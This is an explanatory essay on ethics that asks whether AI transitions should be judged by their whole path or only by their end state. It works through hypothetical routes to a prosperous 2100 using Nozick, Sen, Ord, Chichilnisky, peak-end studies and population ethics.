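# Should AI transitions be judged by their path or only by where they end?

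## What is the difference between judging the path and judging the end?

An AI transition is the period in which a society moves from today's artificial intelligence to systems that transform its economy, science and government. It may lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Anyone who prefers one possible transition to another is using some standard to compare them, often without stating it. Some people look only at the world a transition finally produces. Others look at how people fare along the way, or at whether those people had a say. People who use different standards can rank the same transitions differently, and the disagreement matters most when a better future seems to require hardship or coercion now.

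AI has advanced far enough to make the choice of standard a practical matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent AI evaluation group METR, draws on internal data from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AP (2026) reported the finding amid calls for a slowdown. Later the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checkable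 code, and two organisations behind the checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

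### Three routes to one world

Suppose three different transitions lead to the same world in 2100. Superintelligence has made everyone prosperous, and the laws, freedoms and spread of wealth are identical in all three cases.

On the agreed route, the change takes forty years. Voters and legislatures approve each large step, and those who gain from the new systems compensate those who lose. On the rushed route, companies and governments bring in the new systems as fast as they can. Ten million people lose their livelihoods and live in hardship for twenty years without compensation, and some die before the prosperity reaches them. On the seized route, a small group takes control of the most capable systems and, through them, of the state, without ever asking anyone's permission. The group follows the agreed route's timetable and pays the same compensation, so daily life is just as comfortable.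 It gives up power once the prosperous world is in place.

Few people would expect such a group to step down, but assuming that it does keeps the outcome the same. A seizure that left a dictatorship behind would lead to a different outcome, and anyone could object to it for that reason alone.

Endpoint-only evaluation ranks transitions only by the lasting state they lead to, so the three routes tie. Whole-path welfare evaluation ranks transitions by how well lives go at every time, including the transition years. The rushed route then comes last, unless its speed brings other people early benefits large enough to offset the hardship, and the agreed and seized routes tie because people live equally well on both. Process-sensitive evaluation ranks transitions partly by how they come about, for example by consent, respect for rights and fair decisions. It is the only one of the three that ranks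 the agreed route above the seized one. Whole-path welfare and process-sensitive evaluation are both forms of path-sensitive evaluation.

| Standard | Agreed route | Rushed route | Seized route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint-only | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Whole-path welfare | Tied for first | Last | Tied for first |
| Process-sensitive | Above the seized route | Depends on which processes count as wrongs | Below the agreed route |

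The tie in the middle row depends on what counts as welfare. If welfare is happiness, and nobody on the seized route minds the new rulers, the tie holds. If governing oneself is part of a good life, people on the seized route have somewhat worse lives, and whole-path welfare is enough to rank that route lower. One can still ask whether the seizure was wrong apart from its effect on the quality of anyone's life.

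Classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should produce the greatest total happiness, belongs in the middle row. It counts every moment of every life, so it is not an endpoint-only view, though people often take it for one. A year of misery in 2040 matters as much as an equal year of misery in 2140. If ten million people suffer hardship for twenty years, that adds up to 200 million person-years of hardship, and a utilitarian would use this total to rank routes that lead to the same world.

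Once the destination is uncertain, a view that counts every moment can behave in practice almost like one that counts only the end. Suppose the prosperous world would hold ten billion people for a million years, or ten thousand trillion person-years, and each year of hardship loses as much value as a year in that world adds. The hardship then amounts to one part in fifty million of what is at stake. A utilitarian who thought that rushing raised the chance of reaching the good world by more than one in fifty million would have to choose the rushed route. Formal criteria for valuing a whole path differ, however, in how they treat such sums.

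### Nozick on history

In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) drew a related distinction about wealth and property, between end-result and historical principles of justice. To apply an end-result principle, a person needs to know only who has what, while applying a historical principle also requires knowing how they came to have it.

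In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, three people, A, B and C, could receive incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or 4, 22 and 13, or 20, 8 and 8. The totals are 31, 39 and 36, so anyone who ranks by total income chooses 4, 22 and 13. But suppose that in this distribution B holds A as a slave and employs C as overseer, and that the three would receive 20, 8 and 8 if A were free. Hardly anyone would still think the incomes were enough to judge by. Knowing how a distribution came about can also show that one that looks bad is acceptable. In the Fraser Institute's *Entitlement Theory*, one child has three Snickers bars while another has 27 hard candies and a Kit-Kat. The second child may have stolen from the first, or the first may love Snickers and have traded everything else away.

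Nozick's own view, the entitlement theory, has three parts: rules for acquiring things that nobody owns, rules for transferring them, and rules for rectifying breaches of the other rules. Nozick summarizes it this way: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." The steps must really have happened. Nozick points out that a thief isn't entitled to stolen goods just because the victims could have given them away freely. Likewise, under a historical principle, rulers on the seized route can't defend themselves by claiming that the public would have approved the same policies if asked.

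For Nozick, a utilitarian who looks at a whole sequence of moments, and gives someone more now because that person had less before, still holds an end-result principle. This utilitarian considers how much people had at each moment but not what anyone did to whom. Judging a whole path by people's welfare therefore falls on the end-result side of Nozick's distinction, even though it takes in far more than the endpoint.

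Nozick would also rank the three routes differently from most defenders of fair process. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each drop twenty-five cents into a box for the player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Everyone gave freely, so nobody else can complain that the result is unjust. By the same reasoning, if customers freely take their business to firms that run on AI, the workers whose incomes collapse suffer a misfortune but not an injustice. Nozick also put taxes on earnings "on a par with forced labor", which would make the agreed route's compensation suspect wherever a majority voted to tax people who had not consented. A strict follower of Nozick could thus prefer the rushed route to the agreed one. Process-sensitive views therefore differ on which processes are fair.

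One general objection to historical principles uses an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Aggressors capture a coercive apparatus that others built through years of murder and plunder, and at once become scrupulous protectors of everyone's rights. Our judgement of that state should surely depend mostly on how it behaves now. The objection is persuasive about whether citizens should accept the reformed state. It has less force against ranking the seized route below the agreed one, because that ranking covers the whole transition, including the seizure. A person can live contentedly under a government and still think it would have been better if it had come to power another way.

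### Sen on outcomes

Nozick contrasted history with results, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), broadened the idea of a result to include history. Sen calls the final result alone the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes the actions, agents and processes that led to it. A candidate who wants to win an election fairly wants a comprehensive outcome, since taking office by fraud would not satisfy that wish. Similarly, a famine that nobody could have prevented and a famine that somebody engineered are both tragedies, but they differ as matters of justice.

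Another of Sen's examples closely fits the agreed and seized routes. Kim decides to stay at home one Sunday and does so. In a second version, thugs order Kim to stay at home and threaten severe punishment for going out. Kim spends the day in the same place either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but in the second version the choice is no longer Kim's. Sen adds that Kim also loses some opportunity, because Kim could not have changed plans and gone for a walk. People on the seized route are in that position for forty years. They get the policies they might have chosen, but they could not have altered them if they had changed their minds.

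Sen aims to show that a person can judge by consequences and still take processes seriously. For Sen, "a consequence is more than just the aftermath", and there is no good reason to leave how people brought about a state of affairs out of its description. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, calls someone who looks only at culmination outcomes a narrow consequentialist and someone who looks at comprehensive outcomes a broad consequentialist.

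Utilitarians leave process out because of welfarism, one of three claims into which Sen divides their doctrine. The first, consequentialism, is that we should judge choices by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism adds that the only relevant thing about a state of affairs is the utility in it, such as people's happiness. Sum-ranking adds that we should total the utilities and ignore how they are spread. Under welfarism, a utilitarian can count all the misery on the rushed route, but can give the seizure of power no weight beyond its effects on how people feel or on whether they get what they want.

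A life-expectancy example that Qizilbash adapts from Sen shows what dropping welfarism can change. Without discrimination, a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71. With discrimination against the woman, each can expect 74. The total is 148 years either way, and the discriminatory arrangement is more equal. Someone who cares only about length of life and its equal distribution ought therefore to favour it, but Sen does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains his verdict in terms of fairness, since equalising life expectancy by biasing health care towards men would override moral claims that belong in a full evaluation.

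Economists and philosophers still dispute whether such a view is consequentialist. According to Qizilbash, the economist Kotaro Suzumura classed Sen's approach as non-consequentialist because it gives weight to choice itself. Sen found the labels uninteresting, and they matter little for comparing AI transitions.

Sen's approach and Nozick's still differ in substance. A broad consequentialist weighs an unfair process along with everything else, while Nozick treats rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person however great the gain. The two views can disagree when one group could stop a far more brutal group from taking power only by taking power first. A broad consequentialist may accept the less brutal group's seizure of power as the better outcome overall, but a believer in side constraints must say that the gain does not justify it.

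Sen is equally wary of judging by process alone. In the sixteenth century, the emperor Ferdinand I declared that justice should be done though the world perish. Sen replies that it would be hard to call a world just if it ended in total catastrophe. His objection matters for AI because some of the feared outcomes are catastrophes on that scale. It is also why the definition of process-sensitive evaluation includes the word "partly".

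### Two reasons to care about a path

People who object to an AI transition in which someone seizes power may do so for either of two reasons. They may think the path matters in itself, so that seizing power is wrong even if everything afterwards goes well. Philosophers call this an intrinsic reason. Or they may have what philosophers call an instrumental reason, which is that the path affects how the transition ends or helps us predict how it will end.

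The invented routes rule out instrumental reasons by fixing the endpoint in advance, but in real transitions the endpoint is never guaranteed. A group that has seized the most powerful AI systems has the means to keep them, and its rule could become a lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, treats preventing autocracy after the arrival of advanced AI as one way to keep humanity's options open. Because early events shape what is possible later, which is called path-dependence, even someone who judges only the endpoint has a reason to oppose a coup.

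A path can also be evidence about where it will end. Leaders who hide accidents and leave ten million people destitute during the transition show something about how they treat people who cannot stop them. Even someone who cared only about the world of 2100 would want to know that.

For this reason, we cannot infer which standard people hold from their condemnation of a coup. A better test is to ask what would satisfy them. Someone with purely instrumental worries should drop the objection if shown proof that the final world will be just as good. Someone with an intrinsic objection would still want the decision made differently or the wrong put right.

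At least one working framework for AI explicitly judges the transition by its end. *Ultimate Outcomes*, a page from an online model of the AI transition, used to list three things that matter in the end, one of them "Transition Smoothness". The current version keeps only existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and the long-term trajectory, meaning the quality of the future after the transition. Turbulence is now listed as a cause because it is a pathway that affects both remaining outcomes. This is correct about causes and makes the model tidier. But if twenty years of hardship for ten million people changed neither the risk of catastrophe nor the long-run future, the final assessment would not count that hardship at all.

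Putting smoothness back on the list would not be an argument for going slowly. The rushed route came last for whole-path welfare only on the assumption that speed brought no large early benefits. If rushing instead brought cures for common cancers fifteen years sooner and saved thirty million lives, an evaluator who counts every year of every life would have to weigh those lives against the hardship of the ten million, and might well prefer to rush. Counting consent would not necessarily favor a slow transition either, since voters who know people with cancer may choose the faster route.

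## How can a whole path be given a value?

An evaluator who wants to weigh the lives that a fast transition saves against the hardship it causes has to put both on one scale. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, does this with a graph. Time runs along the bottom, starting today. The height of the curve at time t, which Ord writes v(t), is the value humanity is producing at that moment, in units per year. The worth of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end, at a time Ord calls τ (tau):

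V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

The value of a path, V, is the area under its curve, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its length in time. For a classical utilitarian, the height at each moment is all the happiness in the world minus all the suffering, so V is the total welfare over the whole path. People with other values can define the height differently. Someone who dislikes inequality can lower the curve when wellbeing is unequal, and someone who values art or knowledge can raise it when these flourish.

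The method assumes that value is roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and that every piece of value can be assigned to a time, so that the total is the sum across times. The second assumption excludes some views, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because whether a new life raises that average depends on people who live at other times. Ord leaves open the separate dispute over how much a larger population adds to the height.

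Ord also warns that the framework covers only considerations of value. If parts of morality don't concern value, "such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules", the user has to add them separately. A broad consequentialist in Sen's sense could still draw a dip in the curve for the year a small group seizes power. Nozick's side constraints don't fit on the graph, because a large enough rise later would outweigh any dip.

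### Arriving a year early

Ord uses the curve to examine a common argument for speeding up progress. Suppose a burst of effort puts science, the economy, institutions and morals all one year ahead of schedule, and they stay a year ahead. The whole curve then shifts one year to the left. Since the curve has mostly risen so far, people at most future dates would be better off than otherwise.

Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, points out that this argument leaves out when humanity ends. If the end date is fixed, because an asteroid strikes or the sun burns out, people skip one year at today's level (worth v₀) and gain one extra year at the final level (worth v_τ), so the benefit is about v_τ − v₀. But the end may also come a year sooner. For example, progress might lead to a weapon that destroys humanity soon after someone invents it. People then skip a year at today's level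 and get nothing in return, so the change is worth about −v₀. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

If a year now is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 10, arriving a year early gains 9 when the end date is fixed, because an extra final year replaces a present one. It loses 1 when the end date also moves a year earlier, because nothing replaces the present year. If p is the probability that the date is fixed, the expected gain is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 10%. Ord thinks this is a promising way to defend the case for progress, though the argument depends on the final years being much better than the present ones.

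If the final world arrives a year early and also ends a year early, it is just as good and lasts just as long, so someone who values only the endpoint would be indifferent to the change. Someone who values the whole path would object because history would have one fewer year like this one, but would welcome the loss if the present contained more bad than good.

Ord's result covers only progress that moves everything forward together, whereas AI might speed up weapons research well before it improves institutions. A year's advance might also let humanity skip a year of exposure to present dangers, which could make the advance good even if every later danger also came sooner. Many economists have missed the problem because their models have no end date, so shifting the curve to the left always adds more of it to the total.

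Even with a fixed end date, the benefit of surviving grows with the length of the future, while the benefit of arriving early does not. Ord calculates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks the latter would be much easier to achieve. Models of the best time to deploy a dangerous technology build on comparisons like this.

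### A gentle path and a harsh one

Two hypothetical transitions show how much a path's value depends on the way its years are added up. On the gentle path, humanity's life has a value of 1 a year for twenty years and 10 a year afterwards. On the harsh path, it has a value of −5 a year for twenty years, meaning that life contains more bad than good. The value then rises to 10.1 a year, perhaps because a forced reorganisation of the economy has left slightly better institutions behind.

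An endpoint-only evaluator picks the harsh path, because 10.1 is more than 10. It would make the same choice if the early years were at −500 or lasted two thousand years.

Someone who adds up the value of every year without discounting has to know how long the later era lasts. The harsh path loses 6 units a year for twenty years, 120 in all, and then gains 0.1 a year, so it comes out ahead only if the later era lasts more than 1,200 years. If that era lasts a million years, the gain is 100,000 units against a loss of 120, and counting every year favors the same path as counting only the end.

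In Ord's terms, the extra 0.1 is a "gain", a permanent rise in the curve by a fixed amount. Ord counts an improvement as a gain only if it would never have happened otherwise, a condition many proposals fail. Suppose people on the gentle path would have developed the better institutions five hundred years later. The harsh path's advantage then lasts only five hundred years and is worth 50 units, which is less than 120, so the gentle path is better however long humanity survives. Anyone who defends hardship by appealing to an enormous future must therefore show that no gentler path would ever have produced the benefit.

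### Discounting

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a unit of value twenty years away counts for about 0.55 today, and one a century away for about 0.05. With these weights, the harsh path loses about 90 units in the first twenty years and gains less than 2 over the rest of time, so the gentle path wins easily. Even if the later era never ended, the harsh path would win only at a rate below about 0.08% a year.

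The curve measures value itself, so the sound reasons for discounting future money do not apply to it. A dollar in 2100 is worth less than a dollar now because people can invest today's dollar and because richer people get less from each extra one. Ord also argues against discounting for impatience, since in experiments people are roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others, such as future generations. He follows most moral philosophers in giving people equal weight whenever they live.

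Risk is harder to set aside, because humanity may not survive to enjoy the later era. Ord would account for this by comparing the probabilities of longer and shorter futures, without treating later lives as less valuable in themselves. The result can still be much the same as if later lives did count for less. If humanity faced a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year on both paths, the later era would last about a thousand years on average, less than the 1,200 the harsh path needs. Even an evaluator with no impatience would then choose the gentle path.

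### Two kinds of dictatorship

Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist and mathematician, wanted a criterion for environmental policies whose costs fall now and whose benefits may arrive a century later. Her *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997) models the future as an endless sequence of generations, each with a level of wellbeing between fixed limits. A criterion must rank any two such sequences, and it must rank one above the other if at least one generation does better in it and none does worse. Chichilnisky adds two axioms, each ruling out what she calls a dictatorship.

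A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if changes to any finite number of generations never alter its ranking. For example, if it ranks one path above another, it still does so however the lives of the first thousand, or the first million, generations on each path are changed. This definition formalizes the idea of judging a path only by where it ends.

The long-run average gives no weight to a temporary loss. It is the limit of a path's average over its first T years as T grows. The harsh path's early loss of 120 units lowers its average by 1.2 after a century, by 0.00012 after a million years, and by nothing in the limit. If the harsh path settled at 10 instead of 10.1, the two paths would have the same long-run average, even though one includes twenty dreadful years for no benefit.

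A plain undiscounted sum would put the gentle path ahead by 120 units however long the later era lasted. An evaluator who adds up every year therefore disagrees with one who looks only at endpoints when the endpoints are the same. If the future never ends, though, both totals are infinite and the plain sum cannot rank the paths. Economists have tried comparing running totals instead and asking which path eventually stays ahead. On that test, the harsh path takes the lead for good after year 1,220. Chichilnisky objects that some pairs of paths swap the lead forever, so the test cannot rank them.

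Discounting has the opposite fault. It is a dictatorship of the present, a criterion whose ranking of any two paths depends only on a finite number of generations. After some date, the weights on all the remaining years add up to too little to reverse the result. At 3%, this happens early in the example. If everyone on the gentle path fell to −5 in year 60 and humanity stayed there for ever, while people on the harsh path enjoyed 10.1 for ever, the discounted sum would still favour the gentle path.

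Discounted at 5%, a year's world output of thirty trillion dollars two hundred years from now has a present value of nearly two billion dollars, because discounting at that rate for that long divides a sum by about 17,000. That is still very little for everything humanity makes in a year. Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), an earlier version of the work, mistakenly puts the present value at a few hundred thousand dollars, about the price of an apartment. It would take closer to four centuries of discounting to reach a figure that low.

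### Mixing the two

Chichilnisky solves this by adding the two faulty criteria together. One is a discounted sum, which responds to what happens to every generation. The other is the level that wellbeing approaches in the long run. (Paths that never settle need a more abstract definition of that level.) The combined criterion is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. She also proves that, under two technical conditions, every criterion that satisfies the axioms has this form, with declining weights on individual generations plus a term for the very long run.

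The theorem does not determine how much weight the long run should get. In the table, the discounted part is a weighted average, discounted at 3%, so that it has the same units as the long-run level. This average is 5.94 for the gentle path and 3.29 for the harsh one.

| Weight on the long run | Gentle path | Harsh path | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (discounting alone) | 5.94 | 3.29 | Gentle |
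| 50% | 7.97 | 6.69 | Gentle |
| 90% | 9.59 | 9.42 | Gentle |
| 97% | 9.88 | 9.90 | Harsh |
| 100% (long run alone) | 10.00 | 10.10 | Harsh |

The harsh path becomes the better one only when the long run gets about 96% of the weight, because that path's permanent advantage is so small. If it ended at 12 instead of 10.1, a weight of about 45% would be enough. The percentages also depend on how one scales the discounted part. With a raw discounted sum instead of an average, the switch in the original example comes at about 99.9%. Two people who both say they give the long run "half the weight" may therefore disagree about which path is better.

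The mixture avoids both dictatorships, but it has a more serious weakness: it gives almost no weight to people who live between the near future and the long run. Suppose humanity's welfare is 10 a year until year 300, then falls to −5 for a thousand years before recovering. At a 3% discount rate, those thousand years lower the discounted average by less than 0.002, and they do not affect the long-run level at all. If the two parts of the mixture have equal weight, a permanent improvement of 0.002 in the long-run level would justify them.

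A constant discount rate also leads to endless postponement. Suppose a society has reached 10 a year and can, whenever it likes, go through twenty years at −5 and then live at 10.1 ever after. Each year of delay makes the hardship count for less today and leaves the long-run level at 10.1. Waiting another year is therefore always better, so no date is best, but a society that always waits never reaches 10.1.

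Chichilnisky also reports that, for a renewable resource such as a forest that people both harvest and enjoy, a best path exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. Such a rate would also give the people of the dark age more weight. She cites tentative evidence that people already discount in this way, at 15% or more for projects of up to about five years and at about 2% for those a century long. The criterion may therefore be close to how people think, though this does not show that they are right to be so impatient about the next five years.

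### Does it matter that things get better?

Ord's area doesn't depend on the order of the years, so a century that climbs steadily from 1 to 10 has the same value as one that sinks steadily from 10 to 1. Many people would say the climbing century was better, and a philosophical argument about individual lives seems to support them.

The philosopher David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves through setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a disastrous midlife to a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better, even if each moment in one life matched an equally good moment in the other, making the totals the same. If wellbeing simply added up, people reading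 a biography would count a happy childhood as a lead over someone whose childhood was unhappy, but nobody reads biographies that way.

Velleman thinks that timing is the wrong explanation for why later years seem to count for more, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose one politician struggles for years and then wins high office, while another struggles for just as long, then wins the lottery and retires. Both lives improve by the same amount, but the election victory rewards the struggle and shows that it was worthwhile, while the lottery win makes it pointless. Velleman concludes that no formula using only amounts of wellbeing and their dates can capture this difference. A person has an interest in how each moment goes and a separate interest in how the whole life goes, and neither can be reduced to the other.

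Philosophers disagree about how much of his view to accept. Richard Kraut (2018), in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that we should add up the good in a life and subtract the bad, and that the story matters only when it affects the person's experience. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape*, finds it plausible that a life with an upward slope is better, but thinks the important question is why.

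Whether the idea applies to history depends on the explanation for it. If an upward slope were good in itself, one could improve a transition by making its beginning worse. The harsh path climbs by 15.1 units and the gentle path by only 9, so a bonus for climbing would count in favour of the harsh path because its first twenty years are so bad, which is hard to accept. Velleman's account avoids this problem because hardship gains a better meaning only when it plays the right part in what follows. On the rushed route in the earlier example, ten million people went without compensation that others could have paid. Their poverty did nothing to bring about the prosperity of 2100, so that prosperity cannot give it a better meaning.

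Velleman's examples also concern one person, who both struggles and enjoys the reward. In a transition, the people who struggle and the people who benefit are often different, and those who die before the prosperity arrives never enjoy it. It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole has a life story of the relevant kind. Velleman argues that one sequence of moments cannot be better than another for a cow, because a cow cannot conceive of itself as lasting through time and so cannot care which sequence it gets. Humanity as a whole is not a subject of experience, so by the same reasoning no sequence could be better for it.

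Individual people, however, can care about the history they belong to. If a woman endures bad years so that her grandchildren will live well, and they do, her own life may be better for it. The order of events then matters somewhat because it affects her life, but this depends on whether she took on the sacrifice as her own, so it isn't a general reason to prefer paths that improve more steeply.

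### Pain with a better ending

Psychologists have found another reason to be cautious about the intuition that a story is better if it ends well. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half had the short trial first. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

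The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. Students who felt the ending improve were more likely to do so. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. When the experiment was repeated without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. Most students remembered correctly which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have refused it for the extra 30.

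The paper explains the result by the peak-end rule: people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect its duration. People judge the suffering of others in the same way, which is closer to what an evaluator of transitions does. In an earlier study that the paper describes, participants read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort.

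The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which made the last moments less painful. Redelmeier and colleagues found that these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. About half of all the patients had another colonoscopy over the following years, and the odds of returning were about 1.4 times as high for those who had the longer procedure.

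*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such studies. Peak and end together had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgements, and duration had almost no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted the judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so people are not ignoring everything in between. The rule may also fit long periods, such as twenty years of economic upheaval, less well than it fits a minute in cold water. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites a study in three countries in which people's judgements of a whole day largely ignored how it ended and followed the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted.

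These experiments are consistent with Velleman's view, because his two lives contain equal totals and his preference depends on what the hardship meant, whereas the extra 30 seconds of cold water meant nothing and only added pain. But the experiments do weaken the evidence from gut reactions to whole histories. Someone who applied the peak-end rule to the harsh path would average −5 and 10.1 and get the same answer whether the bad period lasted twenty years or two hundred. The simplest protection against ignoring duration is to ask, for each year of hardship, whether the people living through it would have had reason to want the hardship to end sooner.

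In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain when this will make the patient remember the whole episode as less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, concludes that doctors who do so without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy, and notes that telling the patient might spoil the effect. A government could similarly add two mild years to the end of a harsh transition so that people remembered it as less bad. On a whole-path evaluation, those two years would still lower the path's value if they were worse than the years they replaced.

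## Whose lives count when the present is weighed against the future?

Adding up the value of a whole path does not settle how much a larger population should add to the total. This matters for AI because different transitions could lead to very different numbers of people, and those who live through a transition may be few compared with those who come later. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies how to compare outcomes that differ in who ever lives or in how many people do.

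Suppose a world government has two plans for superintelligence. Under the modest plan, the ten billion people now alive have good lives, at 80 on a scale of lifetime welfare where lives above 0 are worth living. A trillion people follow them on Earth over ten thousand years, also at 80. Under the expansion plan, the government seizes most private wealth and directs people's labour into a crash programme of space settlement. The ten billion people now alive end up at 30, but a hundred trillion people follow them, at 50.

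On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the expansion plan wins by about 5,000 trillion units to 81 trillion. On the average view, which divides the total by the number of people who ever live, the modest plan wins by 80 to 50. Critical-level views count only the amount by which each life exceeds a fixed level, so a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is worth living. The expansion plan wins if the level is 20 but loses if it is 60, because each of the hundred trillion later people then subtracts 10 units. On person-affecting views, what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. In the narrow form that counts only people who already exist, the modest plan wins by 80 to 30.

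Some of these verdicts change if the later people on the expansion plan live at 90 instead of 50.

| View | Later people at 50 | Later people at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Expansion | Expansion |
| Average | Modest | Expansion |
| Critical level of 20 | Expansion | Expansion |
| Critical level of 60 | Modest | Expansion |
| Narrow person-affecting | Modest | Modest |

The average view and the high critical level favoured the modest plan only because the later lives were mediocre. When those lives are excellent, the 50 units that each living person loses lower the average by just 0.005, and only the narrow person-affecting view still gives the living much protection.

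Each view has a well-known problem, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out in *Population axiology*. The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even if all the lives in it were barely worth living. The average view avoids this, but it can favour adding a few people whose lives are miserable over adding many whose lives are good but below average. It also implies that if everyone's life is dreadful, adding people whose lives are slightly less dreadful is an improvement. Critical-level views lead to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion if the level is low, and they imply that creating many people with decent lives is bad if the level is high.

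Several philosophers have listed plausible requirements for a theory and proved that no theory can satisfy them all, so Greaves concludes that choosing a theory means choosing which intuition to give up. Simon Knutsson disputes one requirement behind most of these proofs, that raising people from good lives to better ones can make up for someone else's misery. Anyone who agrees with Knutsson can reject a transition that ruins some people to make already comfortable people more comfortable.

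### What a second of delay costs

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay means losing about 10²⁹ lives. If only biological people are possible, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

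Despite these numbers, Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed. His reason, as in Ord's comparison between arriving early and surviving, is how long the future could be. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years, and Bostrom thinks utilitarians can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk".

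A view that counts every life can lead to almost the same judgments as one that counts only the end, as in the example of the three routes to 2100. The effect is far stronger with Bostrom's numbers. Even on his lower figure, a delay of a thousandth of a second loses as many lives as the ten billion people now on Earth. Over a billion years, that figure comes to about 3 × 10²⁹ lives. A change of one in thirty billion billion in the chance of securing them would outweigh the lives of everyone now on Earth.

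A total utilitarian will choose open government and patient testing, and accept a long delay to get them, if they make catastrophe less likely. Total utilitarianism therefore doesn't automatically favour a harsh transition, but in this case people alive now do well only because treating them well happens to be safer.

Theories that don't simply add up the value of each life can give less weight to the number of lives. According to Tarsney and Thomas (2024), this difference seems crucial to whether humanity's long-term survival should take priority over the welfare of people alive today. But some of these theories may give numbers more weight than they appear to. Suppose a huge number of people, N, exist whatever anyone chooses, perhaps on distant planets, with average welfare b. Adding a much smaller number, n, at welfare w changes the overall average by about n(w − b)/N. The average view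 then behaves like a critical-level view with b as its level, and the effect of adding people is proportional to n.

Bostrom's argument for delay doesn't apply to person-affecting views, but these views don't always favour caution. If nobody now alive will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction is bad on these views because it cuts perhaps forty years from each existing life. Bostrom considers that a terrible disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. However, advanced technology might stop ageing soon enough to save some living people, who could then enjoy enormously long and rich lives. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Someone who cares only about existing people must then weigh their risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age first, a trade-off Bostrom returned to in 2026. An impersonal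 view, which also counts people whose existence depends on what we choose, can therefore favour a much slower transition than a person-affecting view.

### Different paths, different people

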